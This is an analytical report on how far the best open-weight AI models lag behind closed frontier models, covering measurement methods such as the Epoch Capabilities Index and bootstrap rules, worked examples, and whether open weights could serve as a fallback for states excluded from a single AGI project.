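# The lag between closed frontier models and the best open-weight models, as a fallback for states outside a single AGI project

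## Open weights, the closed frontier and states left out of a single project

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's further consent. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones in capability, but not by long. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier.

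That delay matters to governments that control no leading AI developer. If a single national or international project held the frontier of AI, meaning the highest capability of any model at a given date, states outside it could still download whatever models open-weight developers had published. If those models were only a few months behind the frontier, exclusion might seem bearable. Whether it would be bearable depends partly on technical facts about weights and partly on how the project would behave, which can only be guessed at.

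### What model weights are

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs that turn an input (such as a question) into an output by passing numbers through layers of connected units. The weights are the numbers that represent the strength of those connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts them among a model's parameters, the numerical components that a model learns from data. The developer's computers, rather than programmers, set the weights during training. They run the network on a vast number of examples and adjust the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good enough to be useful.

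Training leaves the developer with a very large file of numbers. Qwen3-235B, which the Chinese company Alibaba published in July 2025, has 235 billion parameters. Producing such a file is expensive, and the cost is usually expressed as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed during training. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone who has a copy can run the model on new inputs, which is called inference, without paying to train it. Most of the case for open weights as a fallback comes from this difference in cost.

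### Downloading a model, buying access and receiving outputs

A state that downloads a model's weights can run the model on its own machines, for any purpose, with nobody watching. It can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on data it chooses. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the release also includes the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), a full description of the architecture and enough code to run the model. The user can then see the probability the model assigns to every possible next unit, and the version in use stays fixed.

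Developers also cannot recall open weights once they have released them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats this mainly as a danger, because users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A government that fears losing access will see that permanence as the main attraction of open weights.

A customer who buys access through a service instead sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. Michaelov and colleagues describe what happens in between as a hidden procedure that may involve several models, filters and instructions. The provider can change any of these. They cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models from the American company OpenAI, had to decide whether a number was prime. The results differed sharply between the March and June 2023 versions of the same models. OpenAI has since retired both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody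 outside the company can repeat the test on them.

Governments can also stop providers from serving customers. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter did not specify the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Washington think tank Brookings explains that Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported on 1 July that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and access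 had resumed.

This cut-off was relatively mild, since it lasted under three weeks and did not affect Anthropic's other models. But a foreign ministry or hospital that had built its work around Fable 5 could only switch to something else in the meantime. An order of that kind cannot shut off a copy of a model that is already on a foreign server.

Some services are narrower from the start. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, only to customers it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. An outsider may also get only some of a model's outputs, with no access to the model itself. A developer could hand over a drug design, or a list of flaws in a power grid's software, without letting the recipient query the model that produced it. The recipient benefits, perhaps greatly, but the developer chooses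 which problems the model works on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, labels a few systems in its public table "Unreleased", including a mathematics system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2026.

### What a download does not include

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", although people often use them interchangeably. Bengio and colleagues define an open source model as one that comes with its essential components, such as source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Experts still disagree about which components the term requires. Many open-weight releases omit the training data or the full training code, and Özcan and colleagues think calling them "open" overstates how transparent they are.

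A state can run and adapt an open-weight model, but without its training data it cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check what it learned from. Its engineers also cannot learn from the weights how to train the next model. If the developer stops publishing, the state is left with a model that becomes more outdated every month. This is presumably part of why Chatham House, the London policy institute, cautions that relying on open models such as DeepSeek's and Meta's may still be a form of dependence for middle powers (states with some international influence, other than the United States and China).

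Licences are a smaller obstacle. Some developers forbid certain uses of their weights, and Epoch's table separates "unrestricted" from "restricted use" releases. These restrictions may be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it. A government that needed a model in an emergency would probably ignore the licence.

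Hardware is a harder problem. A state that has downloaded the weights still needs specialised chips, data centres and electricity to run them. Governments can also restrict hardware through export controls more easily than they can restrict a published file. Brookings points to the licence requirement that the United States imposed in 2025, and later reversed, on sales to China of Nvidia's H20 AI chip.

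Even so, some states already build on open weights by choice. Ukraine chose Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, as the basis for its national language model. The Ukrainian contribution to a Tony Blair Institute report explains that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". Ukraine wants to own only the part it adds, and is content for Google to have done the rest.

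### Lag and capability gap

Researchers usually measure how far one model is behind another with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anyone with access to both models can run them on the same benchmark and compare their scores.

Scores allow two comparisons that are easily confused. The lag is how long ago the closed frontier was at the level the best open-weight model has reached now. The capability gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same date.

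The capability gap can change while the lag stays the same. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 50 on a benchmark on 1 January, and its successor scores 70 on 1 April. The same day, a company publishes an open-weight model that scores 50. The lag is three months and the capability gap is 20 points. If the successor scored 53 instead, the lag would still be three months, but the gap would be 3 points.

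So to judge how much weaker a model "three months behind" is, a government also has to know how fast the frontier moved during those months and whether the frontier model's extra points correspond to anything the government needs done.

### The single project and the states outside it

A single project is a national or international project that alone develops the most advanced AI. It might come about by agreement between states, by a law that forbids rival efforts, or because one actor outspends everyone else. Proposals differ a good deal over its design. An excluded state is one with no share in the project's weights or decisions.

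Such a state could not run the project's best model in its own territory or examine it for hidden faults. It would have no vote on what the project built next, who could use the results or what they would pay. It might still receive a service, possibly a generous one, but the project could change the terms. The June 2026 order suggests that an alliance with America would give the state little protection, since the order covered any foreign national, including citizens of America's closest allies.

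An excluded state's fallback is whatever it can still do if the project refuses it access or offers bad terms. It could try to train its own model, alone or with partners. Downloading an open-weight model would be cheaper and quicker, if that works.

### The fallback argument

Defenders of this course can argue that anyone can download a model that is a few months behind the best. If the project refuses to serve an outsider, the outsider can run that model instead, so the refusal sets it back only those few months. It does not have to trust the project or ask it for anything. The project's managers would know this, so they would have less to gain from threatening a refusal. The quality of a fallback therefore matters in bargaining even if nobody ever uses it.

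The think tank ORF Middle East comes close to this position on present-day markets. It holds that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work, at a fraction of the price of American closed models, and that middle powers should arrange their affairs around being able to leave a supplier. It is not writing about a single project, however, and the step from one setting to the other is a large one. To get to the conclusion that exclusion costs only a few months, a defender has to establish four things:

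1. The published figures measure the lag correctly.
2. The excluded state can run the model that it downloads.
3. Being a few months behind matters little.
4. The lag stays short once the single project exists.

The argument fails if any one of them is false.

The lag is hard to measure because nobody outside a company can test a model that the company has not released. Raschka's comparison counts only publicly available closed models, and he notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The measured lag also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies, has separate estimates for general capability, cyber skills and assembling IKEA furniture, and a government should care about some of these much more than others.

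Running the model may be the easy part for a rich country with its own data centres, but elsewhere it depends on chips that foreign governments can withhold. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* discusses a "third stack", an alternative to American and Chinese technology that middle powers would assemble from open-source models and varied hardware. It would be viable only if a coalition of them agreed on standards and pooled their purchasing power, which may well be hard to organise.

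A state that relies on open-weight models stays behind the frontier for as long as the lag lasts, which the claim that a few months matter little can obscure. The lag hardly matters for translating documents or answering tax queries. That is less clear for a state that must defend its networks against someone with the newer model, since a good deal of damage can happen in three months. Stanford FSI allows for such cases, saying that countries with open models may still want assured access to the frontier for a small number of exceptional capabilities.

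Existing measurements cannot settle whether the lag would stay short under a single project. They all come from a period when several companies compete, sell access to their best models and publish a fair amount about them, and a single project might do none of this. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* warns middle powers against assuming that they will be able to get AI somewhere because innovations usually spread; a state that plans on that basis may end up scrambling for access at the last moment, on whatever terms it can get.

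*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay on whether countries such as Germany and Japan should build their own models, takes the doubt further. Its premise is that middle powers can rely on neither American closed systems nor open-source alternatives. It argues that they should still put access to the American frontier first, but should also train sovereign models as an "always-on fallback", without trying to match the best. The proposal still treats a weaker model as worth having, but doesn't assume that others will keep publishing one.

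## How the lag is calculated

To calculate how many months an open-weight model lags behind closed models, analysts find the date when closed models were equally capable. They need a scale that covers models from different years and a rule for deciding when two models are equally capable. Analysts have used several scales and rules, and the resulting lags can differ by months.

### One score from many benchmarks

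A single benchmark is a poor scale for comparing models released years apart. Models from 2026 get nearly everything right on a test easy enough to separate the models of 2023, and the older models all score close to zero on a test hard enough for the newer ones. Developers and researchers also tend to run new models on new tests, so two models from different years may have few tests in common.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to get around this. It combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. Its method comes from item response theory, which Epoch AI says began in educational testing as a way to compare students who had sat different exams. Suppose model A has taken tests 1 and 2, and model B has taken tests 2 and 3. We can compare A and B by their scores on test 2, then use their other scores to estimate how hard tests 1 and 3 are relative to test 2. With enough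 overlaps, every model and test can be placed on the same scale, even though no model has taken every test.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts this into a formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and scores rise quickly as models pass that level. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

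For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts a score of 50% for a model with a capability of 150, 73% for a model at 160, 88% at 170 and 95% at 180. Each ten-point step in capability raises the score by less than the one before, with the gain falling from 23 percentage points to 7. The ECI is meant to recover the equal steps in capability from these scores.

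Starting from only the percentages, Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. The resulting scale is arbitrary, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Stretching the scale doesn't change the predictions either, as long as the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The scale has no maximum. A gap of 8 points is two-fifths of the distance between those two models.

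Some features of the index affect any lag calculated from it. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is very good in its field. Many models can also run at several levels of effort, but *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong that builds a variant of the index, notes that Epoch AI gives each model one value, using its best score on each benchmark.

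Old scores can also change when new results come in. OpenAI's o3 had a score of 144.16 at high effort in the table that accompanied Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis of open-weight models, and it has 147.27 in the May 2026 table. Part of that change may come from merging the effort levels, which had separate scores in the earlier table. A change of 3 points is large when the whole gap between open and closed models is around 8, so anyone calculating a lag should take both models' scores from the same edition of the table.

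### Counting the days

Epoch AI's most detailed estimate of the lag covers the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, the calculation goes like this:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest ECI among those already out.
2. Look back along the closed frontier for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open-weight model.
3. Count the days since that date.

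The average of the 148 counts is the lag.

The word "significantly" in step 2 matters because every ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results. A different set would have produced a somewhat different score, so a one-point lead may be due to luck.

Epoch AI uses a method called the bootstrap to estimate how much luck could affect the scores. It draws benchmark results at random from the full set, returning each one before drawing the next, until it has a new set of the same size. Some results will appear two or three times in the new set and others not at all. Epoch AI then refits the whole index to the new set, which gives every model a slightly different score, and repeats the process many times. If a model's score hardly changes from one redraw to the next, it does not depend much on any particular result.

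The comparison between two models is paired, meaning it uses their scores from the same redraw. A redraw that leaves out several hard benchmarks may raise or lower many models' scores together, and pairing cancels most of that shared movement. The uncertainty ranges in the table are a poor guide to which model is better, because two ranges can overlap a good deal even if one model scores higher in nearly every redraw.

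Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of redraws. This is generous, since an open-weight model can lose 19 out of 20 redraws and still count as level. The rule follows the usual scientific practice of not claiming a difference without strong evidence, but a lack of strong evidence that the closed model is better does not show that the two are equal.

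This method can make the lag look shorter when researchers have tested an open-weight model on only a few benchmarks. The model's score then swings widely between redraws, which makes 5% easier to reach.

The generosity sometimes seems right. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI also ignored differences that were not statistically significant. It counted the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, although DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126. It would be odd to say that DeepSeek-V2 was still behind because of one point.

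### Four months or six

Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months under the 5% rule. The same benchmark results give an average of six months if the open-weight model's point estimate (its single best-guess score) has to be higher than the closed model's.

Calculating the capability gap requires no such rule. Epoch AI's average gap over the same days is 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

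Dividing the gap in points by the closed frontier's yearly gain gives a check on the lag in months. In Epoch AI's table, the frontier rose from 130.00 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 159.35 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year. From GPT-5 onwards, the rate was closer to 13. At 15 points a year, an 8-point gap equals about 6.4 months.

This fits the six-month figure much better than the four-month one. At the same pace, four months of progress adds only 5 points, so the 5% rule in effect ignores about 3 of the 8 points by which the open-weight models trail. Six months is probably the better estimate for a government that wants to know how far behind the closed frontier it would be if it relied on open-weight models. Four months is roughly the shortest lag consistent with the test results.

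### An example: Kimi K2.6

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its ECI is 151.60. These are the closed models that matter for its lag, with their scores from Epoch AI's table:

| Closed model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 13 November 2025 | 149.71 |
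| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.19 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.73 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 |

GPT-5 Pro barely raised the record that GPT-5 had set, and GPT-5.1 did not raise it at all. Gemini 3 Pro then raised it from 150.21 to 153.45, passing the level that Kimi K2.6 would reach on its release 153 days later. On point estimates, Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged the frontier by about five months.

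The lag is counted from the middle of November, when Gemini 3 Pro replaced GPT-5 Pro, the newest record-holder that Kimi K2.6 beats. Counting from GPT-5 Pro itself would make the lag 195 days, or more than six months, but that seems less fair because GPT-5 Pro was still the best closed model anyone could use from October until mid-November.

The 5% rule could shorten the lag considerably. Kimi K2.6 is less than 2 points below Gemini 3 Pro, so it may well win at least 5% of redraws against it. If it does, but wins fewer than 5% against GPT-5.2 Pro, the count starts on 11 December 2025 and the lag at release is 130 days. If it also wins 5% against GPT-5.2 Pro, the count starts on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models, and the lag is 74 days. A small difference in how often Kimi K2.6 wins could therefore change its lag by eight weeks, and the individual redraws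 are needed to determine which figure is right.

When closed developers speed up, the capability gap widens at once, but the lag still grows by only one day per day. On 20 April the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, and the gap rose to 7.8 points. The lag rose from 153 to 156 days, as it would have without the release, because a new closed model doesn't change the date on which the frontier passed Kimi's level.

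The calculation also ignores models without a score. DeepSeek published DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April, but it has no ECI in the table, so Kimi K2.6 still counts as the best open-weight model for the rest of the period. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have been better, as it beat all earlier open-weight models on another index. Models that no outsider can test are also missing, which is a larger problem for closed models.

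### Lag at release and lag today

Between releases the best open-weight model stays the same while the calendar moves on, so the lag grows by one day every day. It can drop only when somebody publishes a better open-weight model. The scores in Epoch AI's table produce this pattern for the first five months of 2026, using point estimates:

| Best open-weight model | Period | Lag on first day | Lag on last day |
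|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1–26 January | 260 days | 285 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January–19 April | 173 days | 255 days |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April–28 May | 153 days | 191 days |

The lag averages about seven months over the whole period, a month more than Epoch AI's own figure for point estimates. Small differences in the dates used for the models might explain this.

A better open-weight model does not always shorten the lag. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on 7 April with a score of 149.94, higher than Kimi K2.5's 148.22. If it counts as open-weight, it was the best open-weight model for two weeks. But both scores are just under GPT-5's 150.00, so the lag would still have been counted from GPT-5's release in August 2025.

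Because of this pattern, "the lag" can mean the lag on the day an open-weight model came out or the lag today. Raschka gives both for Kimi K3.1 Pro. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November 2026, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon had released the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December, but Ergo scored 323 to Kimi's 337, so it did not reset the lag.

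Raschka does not account for chance differences, so his method is closer to Epoch AI's point-estimate version than to the 5% rule. He takes his scores from a different index, the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He avoided the company's Intelligence Index because its tests change between versions.

The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model is released, and it grows until a better one comes out. Suppose a better open-weight model appears every four months and is always three months behind the closed frontier at release. The lag measured at release would always be three months, but a state that always used the best open-weight model available would be between three and seven months behind, and five on average.

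*How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the lag at release throughout. It charts only the open-weight models that beat every earlier one, 23 of 324 as of 17 June 2026. The chart is a good way to see whether open-weight developers are getting quicker at matching closed models, but it leaves out the time between releases, when a state would be using the older model.

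Epoch AI's October 2025 method does include the waiting time. It averaged over ECI levels rather than days, measuring how much later open-weight models reached each level than closed models did. In the invented example above, this also gives an average of five months, because closed models reached the levels that an open-weight release jumps over at different times. Epoch AI's average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. It is therefore reasonable to compare this with the 2026 figure of four months, though the methods are not identical and both periods contain only a handful of important releases.

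### Other scales

The choice of index can matter even more than the choice of rule. DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024. On yaroslavvb's chart, which uses the Intelligence Index, it was level with Claude 3 Opus, so its lag was 9.8 months, the widest on the chart. But in Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3 scores 6 points higher than Claude 3 Opus. The first closed models to reach its level there were OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, which makes the lag about three and a half months.

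One reason may be that yaroslavvb applies a 2026 version of the Intelligence Index to models of every age. Its benchmarks are hard enough to test current models, so older models score low and their ranking becomes unreliable. A note on the page gives this warning for models from 2023. Yaroslavvb also manually excludes Solar Mini because the index ranked it above models that were clearly stronger at the time. The ECI includes easier benchmarks that can distinguish between older models, so its estimate for 2024 is probably more trustworthy.

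This problem is worse with a single benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor*, another LessWrong post, explains the design trade-off. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard separates models well near that level and poorly elsewhere. Varying the difficulty widely covers a broader range of models, but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

The ECI formula shows how measuring the lag on a single benchmark can mislead. Kimi K2.6 has an ECI score of 151.60 and GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.35. On an invented benchmark with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 155, the formula predicts 42% for Kimi and 61% for GPT-5.5 Pro, which looks like a large lead. If the difficulty is 120, it predicts 96% and 98% for the same two models. Most people would call them equal, and a lag measured on this easier benchmark could be close to zero.

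A government that mainly wants to write software would learn more from a good coding benchmark than from an index that also covers mathematics and general knowledge.

Another approach measures capability by the length of task a model can complete, in terms of how long the task takes a skilled person. If this length grows by a constant factor over time, one can fit a trend line to the closed models and read off when the line passed the open-weight model's level. The calculation is short:

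lag = doubling time × log₂(closed task length / open task length)

As an invented example, suppose the best closed model can do eight-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can do two-hour tasks, and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months. Eight hours is two doublings above two hours, so the lag is eight months. The lag is proportional to the doubling time, so if doubling took six months, the same two models would be a year apart.

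A trend line smooths out the jumps between releases. It also keeps the lag from depending on whether one closed model happened to score slightly above or below an open-weight one. But using one means assuming that progress has been steady. If closed models didn't improve for half a year and then improved sharply, the line would show levels of capability on dates when no model had reached them.

### The lag behind today's best model

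All these methods measure only how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026 the best closed model on Raschka's chart was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368. The 93-day lag is for Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337, which closed models had already passed in September. The lag for a score of 368 will be unknown until an open-weight model reaches it.

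An excluded state would care about this more than about the backward-looking figure, because it wants to know when it will be able to download a model as good as the one it has just lost. Past lags are some guide to that if closed and open-weight developers carry on as before, but a change on either side takes time to show up in the figures. If open-weight developers stopped publishing tomorrow, the lag would grow by only a day each day, and for the first few months it would look much like an ordinary wait for the next release.

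## What the measurements show, from GPT-4 to December 2026

Published estimates of the lag range from two to 22 months. Some of that variation reflects real changes in how quickly open-weight developers caught up, but much of it comes from the choice of measure.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no open-weight model matched it for over a year. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released on 23 July 2024, matched it after about 16 months. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the benchmark, and about a year behind overall.

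Raschka puts the lag of the same Llama model at 71 days. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before 23 July, so GPT-4o was apparently the first closed model to reach Llama's score on the Progress Index. The two models are also close on the ECI, with Llama at 128.05 and GPT-4o at 128.42 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table.

Both lags can be right, because the closed frontier hardly improved in the meantime. GPT-4 has about 126 points in that table, so GPT-4o was little more than 2 points better after 14 months. When progress is this slow, a model slightly better than GPT-4 counts as a year ahead of one that only equals it.

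Frontier progress then sped up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Gaining one point therefore took about two months at the slower rate and takes less than four weeks at the faster one.

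Two Epoch AI estimates of the lag disagree, although both cover 2023 and most of 2024. The November 2024 report put it at about a year, and the October 2025 analysis put it at 3.5 months. Differences in method and period help to explain the gap. The later analysis averaged the lag over levels of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Closed models reached most of the levels above GPT-4 after the summer of 2024, and open-weight models then followed within months, so the long wait for a GPT-4 equivalent probably counts for less than it would in an average over days. The later analysis also covers most of 2025 and ignores differences small enough to be due to chance. The 2024 report compared models on individual benchmarks, which date models less reliably than an index does.

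So the shorter average does not show that the longer one was wrong. A state that lost access to GPT-4 on its release day would have waited 14 months for a downloadable equivalent if DeepSeek-V2 counts as one, as it does in the October 2025 analysis. If only Llama 3.1 405B counts, the wait would have been 16 months.

### DeepSeek-R1

Open-weight developers took much less time to match the next big closed advance. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 followed in December. DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025.

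Raschka puts R1 130 days behind the closed frontier at its release on 20 January. The first reasoning models came out 130 days earlier, on 12 September, so R1 had matched them on the Progress Index but probably had not matched the full o1.

Other estimates put R1 closer to the frontier. An Epoch AI newsletter from that month described it as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. If R1 matched the full o1, it lagged by only about six weeks.

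According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, a July 2026 report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, found that closed models led open ones by 8.04 percentage points across leading benchmarks in January 2024 and by 0.5 points that August. Their lead was close to zero in February 2025, after R1's release, and has since widened to 3.3 points. These are capability gaps, so they do not convert directly into months.

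*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is less favourable to R1. It divides the history of language models into three eras and chooses a few benchmarks typical of each. It then scales the scores on each benchmark so that the best is 100, and averages them. On the benchmarks for the reasoning era, R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek closed that gap with a revised R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after the release of o1-preview.

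Depending on the measure, R1 was therefore almost level with o1, four months behind it, or yet to catch up. R1 looks best in series that compare scores on the same date, partly, perhaps, because of when it was released. In Epoch AI's table of record-holders, o1 held the closed-model record from 17 December 2024 until Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro surpassed it on 31 March 2025, and R1 came out during that period. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December 2024, but did not release it until April, so o3 was not yet part of the released frontier.

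R1 was probably still an impressive feat of catching up, because reasoning models were new and other companies had to work out how to build them. But its lag isn't the smallest in every series. On Raschka's chart, three other models had smaller lags at release: Llama 3.1 405B (71 days), Kimi K3 (95 days) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (64 days).

### General capability in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag on the ECI was 3.5 months up to October 2025 and four months for early 2026, a difference small enough that it may mean nothing. The average capability gap also hardly changed, going from about 7 points to 8.

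The US government has its own estimate, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It then combined results from 15 benchmarks and 35 models into a single scale, much as Epoch AI does, but its formula omits the separate slope for each benchmark.

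CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as good as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, the same as Epoch AI's average for early 2026 when comparing point estimates.

Z.ai had claimed more for GLM-5.2, placing it between Claude Opus 4.7, then only two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8 on coding, for a similar amount of generated text. On CAISI's own unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. But Z.ai's claim has some outside support. The testing company vals.ai ran GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 through the same software on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public test of command-line work, and they scored within a point of each other. A government that picked its fallback from public coding scores could thus have thought it was two months behind when four months or more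 was closer to the truth.

The vals.ai scores appear in an update to Mozilla's report, which also gives a lag based on task length. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*, Mozilla took its data from METR, a research nonprofit that measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. Mozilla fitted separate trend lines to closed and open-weight models. For tasks of 8 to 12 hours, the open-weight line is 4.4 months behind the closed one.

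Mozilla advocates open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Its estimate of a 4.4-month lag agrees well with Epoch AI's figure, so there is no obvious sign of bias there. Mozilla's growth rates need more caution. It estimates that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight ones. At those rates, a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and open-weight models gain about 0.07 of a doubling each month, so the two lines would cross in about eleven months. Open-weight models would then overtake the best closed ones in the second half of 2027, but two fitted lines seem too little evidence for that conclusion.

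Kimi K3, which Moonshot was due to publish at the end of July 2026, is an example of how much the choice of index matters. In mid-July it was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (57 to 60). In September Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, and Kimi K3 was then 9 points behind the newer Claude Fable 5.1 (44 to 53). Tom's Hardware warns that the two editions are not comparable. Part of the wider gap must come from the newer Claude model and part from the new tests, but the four scores are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

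Cloutier and colleagues say that Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on their own set of tests, though SemiAnalysis's staff still prefer Fable for daily work. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release. A buyer could use these results to argue either that Kimi K3 is level with the closed frontier or that it is about three months behind.

The most recent public figures are Raschka's for 3 December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. They are in the same range as the earlier estimates but do not show which of those was best.

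### American and Chinese open-weight models

On the same day, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, as Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's score in early June. American open-weight developers were thus almost three months behind Chinese ones, nearly as far as Kimi was behind the closed frontier.

In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open-weight models, but by the summer of 2025 Chinese developers were clearly ahead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model published on 5 August 2025, has 140.79 points in Epoch AI's table from May 2026. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, published eleven days earlier, has 145.81. At 14 points a year, the difference is about four months of progress. Meta's newest model in that table, Muse Spark, is available only through the company's service.

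The analyst firm RedMonk reached a similar judgement in September 2026. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of its analysis, nearly all of the largest and strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The few exceptions include Nemotron, from Nvidia, and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines. RedMonk's practical threshold is the level of the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025, beyond which it considers AI much more useful. Open-weight models seem to have reached that level in April 2026, or July at the latest, a lag of five to eight months.

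The short lags in the public figures therefore depend on a handful of Chinese companies. If those companies had stopped publishing their weights in the summer of 2026, and Amazon had still released Ergo, a state using the newest American open-weight model in December would have been about six months behind. It would have been further behind in November, before Ergo came out. A state that is unwilling to use Chinese models, for security reasons or under American pressure, is already in much the same position.

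### Cyber skills

Governments have studied the lag most closely for hacking, because attackers can download an open-weight model as easily as anyone else. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber skills of leading models since 2023. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, reports two kinds of test on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

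The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program, breaking a cipher or working out what a piece of software does without its source code. Eighteen need some technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years' experience, 19 suit someone with three to ten years and 8 need an expert. Each model had five attempts at every task.

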